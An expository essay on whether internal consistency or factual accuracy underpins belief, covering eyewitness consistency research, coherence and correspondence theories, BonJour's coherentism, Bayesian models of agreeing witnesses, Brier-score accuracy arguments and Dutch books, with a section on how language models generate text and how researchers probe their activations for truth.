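# Internal consistency and factual accuracy as the basis of belief in humans and language models

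## What is a belief, and what are consistency and accuracy?

A belief is a state of taking something to be true, and it normally shows in what its holder says, infers and does. Most are mundane, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person's beliefs are consistent if they do not contradict one another, and accurate if they are close to the facts. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked which of the two sustains beliefs, and how far either can substitute for the other. People now ask the same questions about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

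Police interviews show that consistency and accuracy don't always occur together. Two robbers might tell detectives that they spent Friday evening at the cinema. Their statements match in every detail because they rehearsed the film, the seats and the bus home, but neither of them was there. A bystander who saw the robbery might describe a grey car on Monday and a blue one on Thursday, and forget the driver's hat the second time, but get nearly everything else right.

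Experiments bear out both halves of the story. Sakrisvold, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Partners under pressure*, compared honest pairs with pairs in which a witness lied to cover for a culprit, and the lying pairs' statements were considerably more consistent. For honest muddle the useful figures come from Gilbert and Fisher, whose results Dianiska and Meissner (2023), in *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, summarise. People recalled the same event twice. Details that turned up both times were right 95% of the time. Details that people dropped the second time were right 93% of the time, and details that they added, 87%. Where the two accounts contradicted each other, accuracy fell to 49%. (If the researchers scored both versions, that is about as high as the figure could go, since two contradictory details cannot both be true.)

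When a witness contradicts themselves, it is a warning that the detail in question may be wrong, but much weaker evidence that the witness is inaccurate overall. In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999), potential jurors rated a departure from an earlier statement as the strongest sign of an inaccurate witness. The researchers then showed people a film of a robbery and interviewed them twice, two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variance in accuracy among witnesses.

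### Truth, justification and persistence

What makes a belief true, what justifies it and what causes it to persist are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Mira believes that the museum opens at ten. Her belief is true if the museum does open at ten, and she is justified in holding it because she read the time on the museum's website. But she may keep the belief for another reason, such as having told six friends to meet her there and not wanting to look foolish. If the museum changes its hours overnight, her belief becomes false, but her justification is as good as it was.

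Some philosophers give consistency, or something like it, a part in truth itself. On the correspondence theory, objective features of the world make a belief true. On a coherence theory, a belief is true because it fits with some specified set of beliefs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Coherence Theory of Truth*). An objection that goes back to Bertrand Russell is that a proposition nobody thinks is true can still fit with some set of propositions. The encyclopedia's example is "Jane Austen was hanged for murder". Coherence theorists reply that nobody believes that set, and that only beliefs people actually hold, or would hold after enough inquiry, count. The question of whether consistent beliefs tend to be accurate is only worth asking if accuracy means closeness to the facts, as the correspondence theorist understands it.

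Coherentism holds that a belief is justified by its place in a mutually supporting system. It is separate from the coherence theory of truth, which most modern coherentists do not hold. Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that coherentism leads to such a theory. He reasoned that coherence is the test of truth, but a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match an independent reality, so truth cannot consist in matching reality. Nicholas Rescher answered that this argument works only if the test is infallible. That seems right, since a smoke alarm is a decent test for fire even though an alarm sounding is not what fire is.

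Why beliefs persist is a question for psychology. In *The Science of Belief*, the philosophers Porot and Mandelbaum hold that people revise beliefs they have no stake in more or less as the evidence requires, but protect beliefs that make up their self-image. If so, accuracy and consistency don't fully explain why people go on believing things.

### Kinds of consistency

A set of beliefs is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. Checking them in pairs can miss an inconsistency. For example, suppose Tom believes that all his cousins live in Bergen, that Ida is his cousin, and that Ida lives in Oslo. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

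Logical consistency is also a weak requirement. "It will rain in Lima tomorrow" and "it will stay dry in Lima tomorrow" contradict each other, but each is consistent with everything Tom believes about his cousins. This is why few people now defend the early version of the coherence theory, which counted a claim as fitting with a set of beliefs as long as it didn't contradict them.

Beliefs also come in degrees. Philosophers write a degree of belief, or credence, as a number from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true), and often treat it as a betting price. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. Her credence that it is open is 0.75, and she should pay up to $0.75 for a bet that returns $1 if it is open and nothing otherwise.

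Credences have probabilistic coherence when they obey the laws of probability, for example

P(not A) = 1 − P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Suppose a diner has a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open and 0.40 that it is closed. She should then be willing to pay $0.75 for a bet that returns $1 if it is open, and $0.40 for a bet that returns $1 if it is closed. If she buys both, she spends $1.15 and gets back $1, so she loses 15 cents either way. Her credences are incoherent even though she never said that the restaurant was both open and closed, so probabilistic coherence is stricter than plain consistency. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. A diner with credences of 0.05 for open and 0.95 for closed is coherent, but her credences are inaccurate if the restaurant is open.

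Mutual support asks for more than the absence of conflict. That Paris is in France and that octopuses have three hearts are consistent beliefs, but neither gives any reason to accept the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, the contrasting case is a set of three claims about a robbery:

- A: John was at the scene at the time.
- B: John owns a gun of the type the robber used.
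- C: John paid a large sum into his bank account the next day.

None of these follows logically from the other two, so the set fails A. C. Ewing's old definition, on which each member of a coherent set must follow from the rest. C. I. Lewis asked only that the rest make each member more probable. For A, that means P(A | B and C) > P(A), and the same must hold for B and for C. The robbery claims pass. Laurence BonJour later added further criteria, among them that a system loses coherence to the extent that it splits into subsystems with few inferential links between them. (Philosophers often call mutual support simply "coherence", which invites confusion with the probabilistic kind.)

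People can also be inconsistent over time. If a colleague says on Monday that a meeting is in room 4 and on Friday that it is in room 5, and she has learned nothing new in between, she is inconsistent. If she changed her answer because she read a notice about the room on Wednesday, she has learned something and is not being inconsistent. People can also be inconsistent across contexts. For example, a doctor might tell her patients that viruses, not cold air, cause colds, but tell her son that he will catch a cold if he doesn't wear his scarf.

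In *The inconsistent suspect*, Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag distinguish four kinds of consistency in testimony: within a statement, between statements, within a group, and between a statement and the evidence. The last is closer to accuracy, because the evidence is the investigators' best way to learn the facts. It also matters whether inconsistent statements contradict each other or one merely omits details that the other includes. In one experiment in the thesis *Come lie with me*, people found contradictory alibi statements less believable than consistent ones, but they did not find statements less believable merely because they had few details in common.

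### Accuracy and calibration

A plain belief is accurate if it is true. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a truth or to 0 for a falsehood, so if the restaurant is open, a credence of 0.75 that it is open is more accurate than one of 0.60. Accuracy is different from completeness, which *The importance of the smallest effect size of interest*, a paper on expert witnesses, defines by the number of correct details in a statement. A witness who says only that there was a car may be entirely accurate but give little useful information.

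Calibration is a match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. When a well-calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. A second forecaster who says "90%" before every wet day and "10%" before every dry one is far more accurate but worse calibrated, because it rains on all of his 90% days instead of nine in ten.

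How well people's confidence tracks the truth depends on how they are asked. Wixted and Wells (2017) report that an eyewitness's confidence is usually a highly reliable indicator of accuracy when investigators use appropriate identification procedures, even though many wrongful convictions have rested on confident witnesses.

### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers broadly agree on what beliefs do but disagree about what beliefs are, and so about how inconsistent a believer can be.

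The majority view is that believing something involves mentally representing it. Jerry Fodor took the representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". On his view, believing that water is H2O means having a mental sentence with that content available as a premise in reasoning and a guide in planning. A mind can hold sentences that contradict each other, so this account requires very little consistency. If a hiker replaces "the peak is 15 km north of the river" with "the peak is 20 km north of the river", her other mental sentences stay the same unless she works out how the change affects them.

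Other representationalists think that the mind stores something more like maps. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, which explains why many beliefs seem to shift together without effort. But a single map can hardly be inconsistent, so map theorists have to suppose that inconsistent people have several. Mandelbaum favours sentences over maps, but he and Porot also think that memory is divided into separate fragments, bodies of belief that guide a person in some situations and not in others. Beliefs within a fragment are consistent with each other, but not necessarily with those in other fragments.

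Porot and Mandelbaum cite a study of smokers as evidence that beliefs are real internal causes. Smokers who had nicotine-free cigarettes but believed they contained nicotine showed the same activity in the ventral striatum (a brain region involved in learning from reward) as smokers who had nicotine and believed it. Smokers who had nicotine but didn't believe it showed less. This is a problem for the view that belief is just a convenient way of talking, but it does not show that the belief has the form of a sentence.

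Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions, such as to assent to the claim, to rely on it in making plans and to be surprised if it proves false, whatever the format inside the head. Imagine an alien, Rudolfo, who steps off a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody has any idea what is going on inside his head. Older versions of the view counted only outward behaviour and had difficulty explaining people who hide their opinions, such as a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thought Stalin's purges wrong. Eric Schwitzgebel's version also counts private thoughts and feelings. Porot and Mandelbaum, who reject the view, note that Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. A believer can have lapses, just as an extravert can have a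 quiet evening, but someone who affirms a claim in speech and ignores it in everything else fits the pattern only in part, and there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether he believes it. The consistency that matters here is mainly between a person's words, inferences and actions, and it comes in degrees.

Interpretationists explain belief in terms of how an observer could interpret behaviour. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do: from physical law, from what its parts are designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions. An observer can see these actions as a single pattern by attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having that belief is just behaving in such a pattern.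 He accepted the odd consequence that a sufficiently complicated chess computer has beliefs. Donald Davidson imagined meeting a speaker of an unknown language and trying to work out, from behaviour alone, what the speaker means and believes. For him, a believer is a being that could be successfully interpreted in this way.

This account requires the most consistency overall, because the observer assumes that the subject is rational. Some inconsistency is acceptable, since Dennett asks for substantial predictive success, not perfection, but pervasive inconsistency would leave the observer nothing to interpret. When two conflicting interpretations do equally well, Dennett and Davidson both accept that there may be no fact about which belief the subject has.

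The question of what a believer *ought* to do arises for all three accounts. Some philosophers hold that a belief is by its nature defective if it is false or conflicts with the believer's other beliefs. Nick Zangwill, for instance, argues that anyone who believes P, and believes that P implies Q, should believe Q. Only someone with beliefs can break such a rule, so showing that a person's beliefs are inconsistent may show that she has gone wrong without showing that she has no beliefs.

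### Language models, instances and probes

A language model is an artificial neural network, many layers of simple units in which every connection carries a number called a weight. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far the network computes a probability for each token that could come next,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be" as the next token. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm runs the model on up to trillions of words and repeatedly adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

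A program generates an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text and feeding the longer text back into the model. It can choose the most likely token every time, but more often it samples, which means drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2 as the capital of Australia, about one sampled answer in five will be "Sydney". The same model can therefore give contradictory answers even when its probabilities haven't changed.

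Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes a method that rewards the model for correct answers in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens because developers pretrained it to do that.

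A model's context is the text it is processing at a given moment, including the user's question and everything earlier in the conversation. The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so if it gives different answers in two conversations, the difference usually comes from the context or from randomness in sampling.

When someone talks to a language model, it is unclear exactly what would have the beliefs. In a talk titled *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argued that people talk to something tied to a particular conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it, and he credits it with "quasi-beliefs". Keeling and Street (2026) discuss whether the person-like characters that a model can simulate have minds or exist only in the user's imagination. The neutral term "instance" here means a language model together with the text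 it is processing. Two conversations with one model are two instances with the same weights, so when their answers conflict, it is not obvious that any one thing has contradicted itself.

Besides a model's answers, researchers can study its activations, the numbers that its units produce as it processes text. To build a probe, they run statements they know to be true or false through the model, record the activations, and train a small classifier on them to tell the true statements from the false ones. They then test the classifier on new statements. If it succeeds, the activations contain information that correlates with truth, at least for statements of that kind.

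That correlation doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers test whether it does by altering the model's activations. In a study of grammar that Millière and Buckner describe, erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is good evidence that the model had been using that information. Researchers can also ask whether a model uses a claim that developers have added through further training. Belief depth is the extent to which the model uses such a claim in other contexts, maintains it when challenged and represents it the way it represents the rest of its knowledge.

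## Is agreement among beliefs a sign that they are true?

Mira believes that the museum opens at ten because its website lists that time. If a friend asks why she trusts the website, she can say that it was right last month. If he asks how she knows that, she can say that she remembers walking in at ten. Each reason is another belief, and he can ask for a reason for it too. Philosophers call this the regress of reasons.

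In *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, BonJour (1978) describes four possible outcomes for a chain of justification. The chain might stop at a belief that has no justification, which would make everything that rests on it arbitrary. It might go on forever, which seems to require infinitely many beliefs. It might circle back, so that Mira trusts the website because of her memory and her memory because of the website. Or it might stop at a belief that is justified without help from any other belief.

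Foundationalists choose the last option. They hold that some beliefs, called basic beliefs, get at least part of their justification from something other than beliefs, such as experience. Descartes wanted his foundations to be self-evident, but most modern foundationalists require less. Weak foundationalists think that basic beliefs start with only a little justification and gain more by fitting with one another. BonJour rejected even this weaker view. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), quoted in UC Davis lecture notes, he argued that a person is justified in holding a supposedly basic belief only if she has other empirical beliefs that support it. On his view, Mira's memory is a good reason only if memories like hers are usually right, and she must also believe that they are.

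Coherentists deny that justification runs along a chain in the first place. On BonJour's 1985 theory it belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, which is justified if it is coherent enough, so there is no first link to look for. But people want justified beliefs because they want true ones, so a coherentist has to connect coherence with truth. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, puts the requirement in terms of probability:

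P(p | S believes p, and S's beliefs are coherent) > P(p | S believes p),

and the probability on the left must also be well above 0.5.

### Isolation and alternative systems

One objection to treating coherence as a sign of truth is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a set of beliefs could be coherent without any contact with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the isolation objection. For example, a novelist can keep every street and birthday consistent across a long series of books, even though the events in them never happened.

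The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system of beliefs, there are others that are just as coherent but incompatible with it. For example, an atlas printed in mirror image would put Portugal to the east of Spain, but its distances would agree with one another exactly as they do in the ordinary atlas. Nobody could tell which atlas was right by checking the maps within each one against each other. If coherence were enough for justification, people who believed the mirrored atlas would be as justified as people who believed the ordinary one.

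### BonJour's long-run argument

A traveller who relied on the mirrored atlas would soon be in trouble, and BonJour answered both objections in roughly this way. *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8* (Hauptli, 2013) sets out his argument as follows.

1. Some beliefs simply occur to people without any inference, such as the belief that a red bus is coming. BonJour called them cognitively spontaneous. His Observation Requirement is that a justified system must include such beliefs and must count some kinds of them as reliable.
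2. New observations can upset a system at any moment. If it keeps receiving them and still stays coherent, without constant revision, for a long time, there must be some explanation.
3. The best explanation is that the world causes the spontaneous beliefs in such a way that they are mostly right, and that the rest of the system roughly matches the world too.
4. So a system of this kind is probably close to the truth, and the more coherent and stable it has been, and the longer it has lasted, the more probable this is.

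BonJour thought it self-evident that long-run coherence needs explaining. Even if he was right, it is less clear that anyone has a belief system that stays coherent for that long. Thomas Kuhn described the history of science as periods of stability that end in revolutions, after which scientists see the old theory as badly wrong. Marshall Swain raised the opposite problem, that some religious believers and people without scientific training have skewed beliefs that are very stable.

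The third step depends on ruling out other explanations. BonJour compared them with Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Random observations would almost never stay coherent for years, so P(E | H), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, is tiny if the hypothesis is chance. But a demon who wants to give people exactly the coherent experiences they have would make the evidence certain. BonJour therefore had to argue that P(H), the probability of the hypothesis before any evidence, is lower for the demon than for an ordinary world. He reasoned that very few of the things a demon might want would lead it to produce this particular pattern of experiences.

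BonJour saw that the same reasoning threatens his own hypothesis, since very few of the ways a world might cause beliefs would make them true. He answered that evolution could explain why there are creatures whose spontaneous beliefs match their surroundings. William Alston replied that it would be "child's play" to invent a similar background story for the demon, and I think he is right. The evidence for evolution also comes from observation, and BonJour was trying to establish whether observation can be trusted.

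BonJour's argument still has some force for anyone who already accepts that the world causes their observations, because those observations would be unlikely to keep agreeing with a mirrored atlas. But the argument gives no reason to accept that premise.

BonJour eventually gave up coherentism because of the Observation Requirement, not because of demons. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), he conceded that a coherentist can't guarantee that a system gets real input from the world rather than a semblance of it. Followers of the mirrored atlas could include in their system the claim that they have reliable spontaneous beliefs that confirm the atlas. BonJour had answered in 1985 that a system counts only if people actually hold and apply it, and that an invented one would break down in use. But a person can tell which system she holds only if she is directly aware of her own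 beliefs, and a strict coherentist can't appeal to such awareness. By 1999 he was defending foundationalism, as *Coherence as a Test for Truth* records.

Haack (1997), in *Reply to BonJour*, argues that the requirement for input from experience is ambiguous. It could mean only that people must *believe* that some of their beliefs come from experience, which is coherentist but doesn't guarantee any such input. If it means that some of their beliefs must *really* come from experience, the input is guaranteed, but justification no longer depends only on how beliefs relate to each other.

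### Davidson and Haack

Donald Davidson looked for the connection between beliefs and the world in what it takes to have beliefs at all. Suppose the speaker in his thought experiment about an unknown language says "tula" whenever it starts to rain. An interpreter will take "tula" to mean something like "it's raining". She could take it to mean "the sun is shining" only by supposing that he is wrong about the weather every time, and nothing he does would support that. In the plainest cases, an interpreter has to assume that a belief is about whatever causes it. Davidson then claimed that beliefs really are the way an interpreter has to understand them, a step that Ankara University's *Epistemology II* identifies as crucial. If he is right, most of anyone's beliefs must be true, and a belief that fits with most of the others is probably true.

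Bueno (2005), in *Davidson and Skepticism*, objects that if each belief could be false, then all of them could be false together, but this doesn't follow. In a raffle with a guaranteed winner, any ticket can lose, but they can't all lose. Bueno makes a stronger point when he says that true beliefs about everyday objects would leave open what is true of things nobody can observe. A village could be right about rain and cattle for centuries while being wrong about what causes fevers. In Davidson's argument, causation ties the everyday beliefs to the facts, and coherence only extends the presumption of truth from those beliefs to others.

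Susan Haack, whose criticisms helped to change BonJour's mind, combines foundationalism and coherentism in a view she calls foundherentism. She compares justification to a crossword, in which the clues stand for experience and the crossing answers for other beliefs. An answer to 1 down is more credible if it fits the answer to 2 across, but, as the University of Southampton's *Justification* notes, a solver can't write in any words that fit the grid. How justified a belief is depends on how strongly the evidence supports it, how secure that evidence is independently of the belief, and how much of the relevant evidence is included. Suppose a man sees a day-old chick clearly from two feet away and believes it is female. Normal observers can't tell the sex of a day-old chick, so what he sees does little to justify his belief.

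BonJour liked Haack's general approach but doubted that she had explained how an experience supports a belief, since an experience isn't a claim and can't imply anything. Haack answers that the evidence includes a true description of the person's state, for example that he is in the state a normal observer would be in when looking at a rabbit in good light. He need not believe this description. She accepts that her standards would fail to indicate truth if there were an evil demon, but thinks no other standards would do better. Another difficulty, raised in lecture notes from the University of Colorado, is that a belief about one's own present sensations seems justified even if no other belief supports it, whereas every word in Haack's crossword analogy crosses another.

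### Two witnesses

Haack and the weak foundationalists agree that coherence can add credibility to beliefs that already have some connection with the facts. A simple model of witnesses shows how much it can add.

A detective thinks there is a 10% chance that John committed a robbery. Each witness says "yes, it was John" 80% of the time if he did it and 20% of the time if he didn't. In 1,000 cases like this, John would be guilty in 100 and innocent in 900. One witness would say "yes" in 80 of the guilty cases and 180 of the innocent ones, so after a single "yes" the probability that he is guilty is 80/260, or about 31%.

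| What the detective hears | Guilty cases left | Innocent cases left | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 0.10 |
| One "yes" | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |
| Two independent "yes" reports | 64 | 36 | 0.64 |
| A "yes" that a second witness copies | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |
| Two "yes" reports from coin-tossers | 25 | 225 | 0.10 |

Two independent reports that agree are much stronger evidence than one, because two witnesses seldom make the same mistake by accident. If the second witness only repeats the first, she agrees with him in all 260 cases and her report adds nothing. If she copies him half the time and otherwise reports independently, the probability that a report they agree on is true is 0.40. Ten newspapers that reprint one agency story therefore count as a single witness, and the same may be true of thousands of documents that repeat one falsehood in a language model's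 training data.

The coin-tossers bear on an old dispute. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement between rather unreliable witnesses can make their story highly probable, as long as each has at least some credibility to begin with. BonJour used the same example in 1985 to argue that they need none, provided that they are independent. The odds form of Bayes's theorem shows why this fails:

odds of guilt after two reports = odds before × [P(yes | guilty) / P(yes | innocent)]².

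For the good witnesses, the ratio in brackets is 4, and squaring it turns odds of 1 to 9 into 16 to 9. If each witness's word alone changes nothing, the ratio is 1, and squaring it leaves the odds unchanged. Michael Huemer gave the first argument of this kind in 1997, and Erik Olsson proved a more general version in 2002.

BonJour's mistake is easy to make because detailed agreement looks too unlikely to be luck. Suppose two people each draw a name from a hat containing a thousand names, and both draw John's. The chance of that is one in a million, whether John is guilty or innocent. Two witnesses who both named John would impress a detective only because she thinks they may have seen something.

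### Does more coherence mean more truth?

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that the more coherent of two sets of reports isn't always more likely to be true, even when other things are equal. Suppose Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the original two, but they can't be more probable, since they include those two and add another. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that Rick's report is also evidence, which makes Jane and Carl more believable. They gave a case in which the larger set is more probable given all the reports than the smaller set was given only its own reports.

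Later results are harder to answer, and stating them requires a measure of coherence. Philosophers have proposed many. David Glass and Olsson proposed the overlap between two claims, P(A and B) / P(A or B), which has its maximum value of 1 whenever two witnesses say exactly the same thing. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)), is higher for agreement on something improbable. If two witnesses both name John, it is 10 when there are ten equally likely suspects and 2 when there are two.

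Olsson proved in 2005 that the rule fails for any measure that, like Shogenji's, can give different scores to cases of complete agreement. A variant of the robbery shows how. Each witness either saw the culprit and names him, or saw nothing and picks a suspect at random, and the detective doesn't know which. Both witnesses name John.

| | Ten suspects | Two suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence on Shogenji's measure | 10 | 2 |
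| Probability of guilt if each witness had a 50% chance of seeing the culprit | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Probability of guilt if each had a 10% chance | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With ten suspects, two witnesses who are guessing are less likely to name the same man, but John was also less likely to be guilty before they testified. Which of these matters more depends on how reliable the witnesses are. However a measure of agreement ranks the two cases, that ranking will be wrong at some level of reliability.

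It may seem unfair to compare cases in which John's guilt had different probabilities to begin with. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's proof, from 2003, avoids this by holding fixed both the reliability of the witnesses and the initial probability that all the claims are true. Imagine a robbery file and an arson file, each with three claims from three independent witnesses. In each file there is a 10% chance at the outset that all three claims are true. In the robbery file there is also a 20% chance that exactly one is false and a 70% chance that all three are. In the arson file there is a 90% chance that exactly two are false. After the witnesses have reported all three claims, the probability that a file is entirely true is

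a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³),

where aₙ is the initial probability that exactly n claims are false, and x is how often a witness reports a false claim divided by how often she reports a true one. For good witnesses, with x = 0.1, the answer is 0.83 for the robbery file and 0.92 for the arson file. For poor ones, with x = 0.5, it is 0.35 and 0.31. Good witnesses seldom make even one mistake, so the main danger is the robbery file's single false claim. With poor witnesses, two mistakes are common, and that hurts the arson file more. A measure that ranks the robbery file as more coherent gives the wrong order for good witnesses, and one that ranks the arson file higher gives the wrong order for poor ones.

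The increase from 0.10 to 0.64 still holds, and agreement between credible, independent witnesses is still evidence. But a coherence score based only on the content of the reports does not always rank sets of reports by probability.

### Coherentist replies

Huemer came to think that his 1997 argument didn't refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he suggests that a single witness has no credibility if a "yes" from that witness leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness doesn't say "yes". Two "yes" reports can still raise the probability under this condition. But the good witnesses in the robbery example meet it too. One "yes" multiplies the odds by 4 and the other witness's failure to say "yes" divides them by 4, so the probability returns to 0.10. Yet a "yes" from either witness raises the probability to 0.31 before we know what the other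 said, so the condition doesn't pick out witnesses who lack credibility.

Huemer's replies to the later proofs are better. Those proofs assume that coherence depends only on what the reports say. Huemer points out that one person making a claim twice produces reports with the same content as two people making it independently, but only the two people give a detective extra evidence. He also argues that a fair comparison would hold fixed the initial probability of each claim, as well as the probability of all of them together. The robbery and arson files don't meet this condition, since the average initial probability of a claim is 0.23 in one and 0.40 in the other. With this restriction, the proof no longer works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that adding such restrictions may make the rule true by definition. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

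Other philosophers accept the proofs and defend a weaker connection between coherence and truth. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, by almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent of two sets of beliefs is usually the more probable. That would make coherence a useful rule of thumb, provided that the sources are independent and have some credibility of their own.

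Incoherence can be informative too. If one good witness says that John did it and an equally good one says that he didn't, the detective knows that one of them is wrong. But her probability that John did it is back at 0.10, and she needs other evidence to work out which witness is wrong. For credences, there is a proof that any incoherent set is less accurate than some coherent one, whatever the facts are.

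## Must accurate beliefs be consistent?

The proof depends on a way of measuring how far credences are from the facts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, subtract the person's credence, square the difference, and add up the squares:

Brier score = Σ (truth value of X − credence in X)².

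The score is a loss, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.6 that a parcel will arrive today (P) and a credence of 0.6 that it won't (not-P). If it arrives, her loss is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it doesn't, the two terms swap and her loss is still 0.52. Ben has a credence of 0.5 in each, so his loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. Ana can therefore tell that Ben's credences are more accurate than hers before she knows whether the parcel will arrive.

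One set of credences dominates another if its loss is lower whatever the facts turn out to be. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set about the same propositions dominates it, and that nothing dominates a coherent set. Bruno de Finetti began this line of work with the Brier score, and in 1998 James Joyce used the idea to argue that anyone who cares about the truth should have coherent credences.

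The proof is easy to follow on a square, with credence in P along the bottom and credence in not-P up the side. Ana is at (0.6, 0.6). The true corner is (1, 0) if P is true and (0, 1) if P is false, and the Brier score is the squared distance to that corner. Coherent credences add up to 1, so they lie on the straight line between the two corners. The shortest path from Ana to this line meets it at a right angle at (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, her squared distance to either corner is 0.02 (from her to the line) plus 0.50 (from there to the corner). Moving to that point therefore lowers her score by 0.02 whether P is true or false. With more propositions, the line becomes a many-sided solid, but the reasoning is the same.

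The guaranteed gain in accuracy is often small. Moving from credences of 0.75 that a restaurant is open and 0.40 that it is closed to 0.675 and 0.325 would lower the diner's inaccuracy score by about 0.011.

Coherent credences can also be very inaccurate. Cleo has a credence of 0.99 that the parcel will arrive and 0.01 that it won't. These are coherent, but if the parcel doesn't come she loses 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.96, almost four times as much as Ana. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees only that *some* coherent credences do better than Ana's. No credences dominate Cleo's, because hers would have been nearly perfect if the parcel had arrived. Perfectly accurate credences, however, must be coherent, since they are 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood.

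Some ways of making Ana's credences coherent could increase her loss. If she lowers her credence in not-P to 0.4 and keeps her credence in P at 0.6, her loss falls to 0.32 if the parcel arrives but rises to 0.72 if it doesn't. Coherent credences are sure to give her a lower loss than her original ones only if her credence in P is between about 0.49 and 0.51.

### What the theorem assumes

Squaring the differences matters. If the loss were the plain distance between credence and truth value, Ana and Ben would both lose 1 whether the proposition was true or false. For any credences in a proposition and its negation, the two possible losses would add up to 2, so no credences could dominate any others.

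Predd and colleagues don't use plain distance because it can give people a reason to exaggerate their credences. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in P expects a plain loss of 0.48 on P if she reports 0.6, but only 0.47 if she reports 0.65. With squared distance, she expects a loss of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65, so she expects to do best by being sincere. Measures with this property are called proper, and the theorem holds for every continuous proper measure that adds up the losses on each proposition. Later proofs by Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss, which *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) cites, don't require the losses to be added up. Joyce defends proper measures by arguing that any coherent credences could be the right response to some body of evidence, and that a measure shouldn't make a person who has responded correctly expect to do as well with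 different credences.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) illustrates with a biased coin. A man knows that the coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and he has a credence of 0.7 in heads and, incoherently, 0.6 in tails. Every set of credences that dominates his includes a credence in heads other than 0.7, so he can get a guaranteed improvement only by ignoring what he knows about the coin. The obvious repair is to lower his credence in tails to 0.3, but this isn't guaranteed to help, because his loss would rise from 0.65 to 0.98 if the coin landed tails. Over many tosses, though, it would cut his average loss from 0.51 to 0.42, the lowest average possible with fixed credences. The theorem establishes that he should change his credences, but he needs the evidence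 about the coin to know how.

The argument also assumes that a person's credences don't affect the facts. For example, a mind reader might control whether P is true. She makes it true for anyone with credences of exactly 0.8 in P and 0.1 in not-P, and otherwise arranges the facts to make people's credences inaccurate. Those incoherent credences would then lose only 0.05, and anyone who changed them would do worse. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew accept that people needn't be coherent in such cases. These cases are rare, though a nervous driver's confidence might affect whether she passes her test.

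### Dutch books

An older argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and de Finetti, uses Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, like the pair that costs the diner 15 cents whether or not the restaurant is open. If someone's credences break the laws of probability, there is always a Dutch book against her made up of bets that are each fair by her own credences. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no such Dutch book exists if her credences are coherent.

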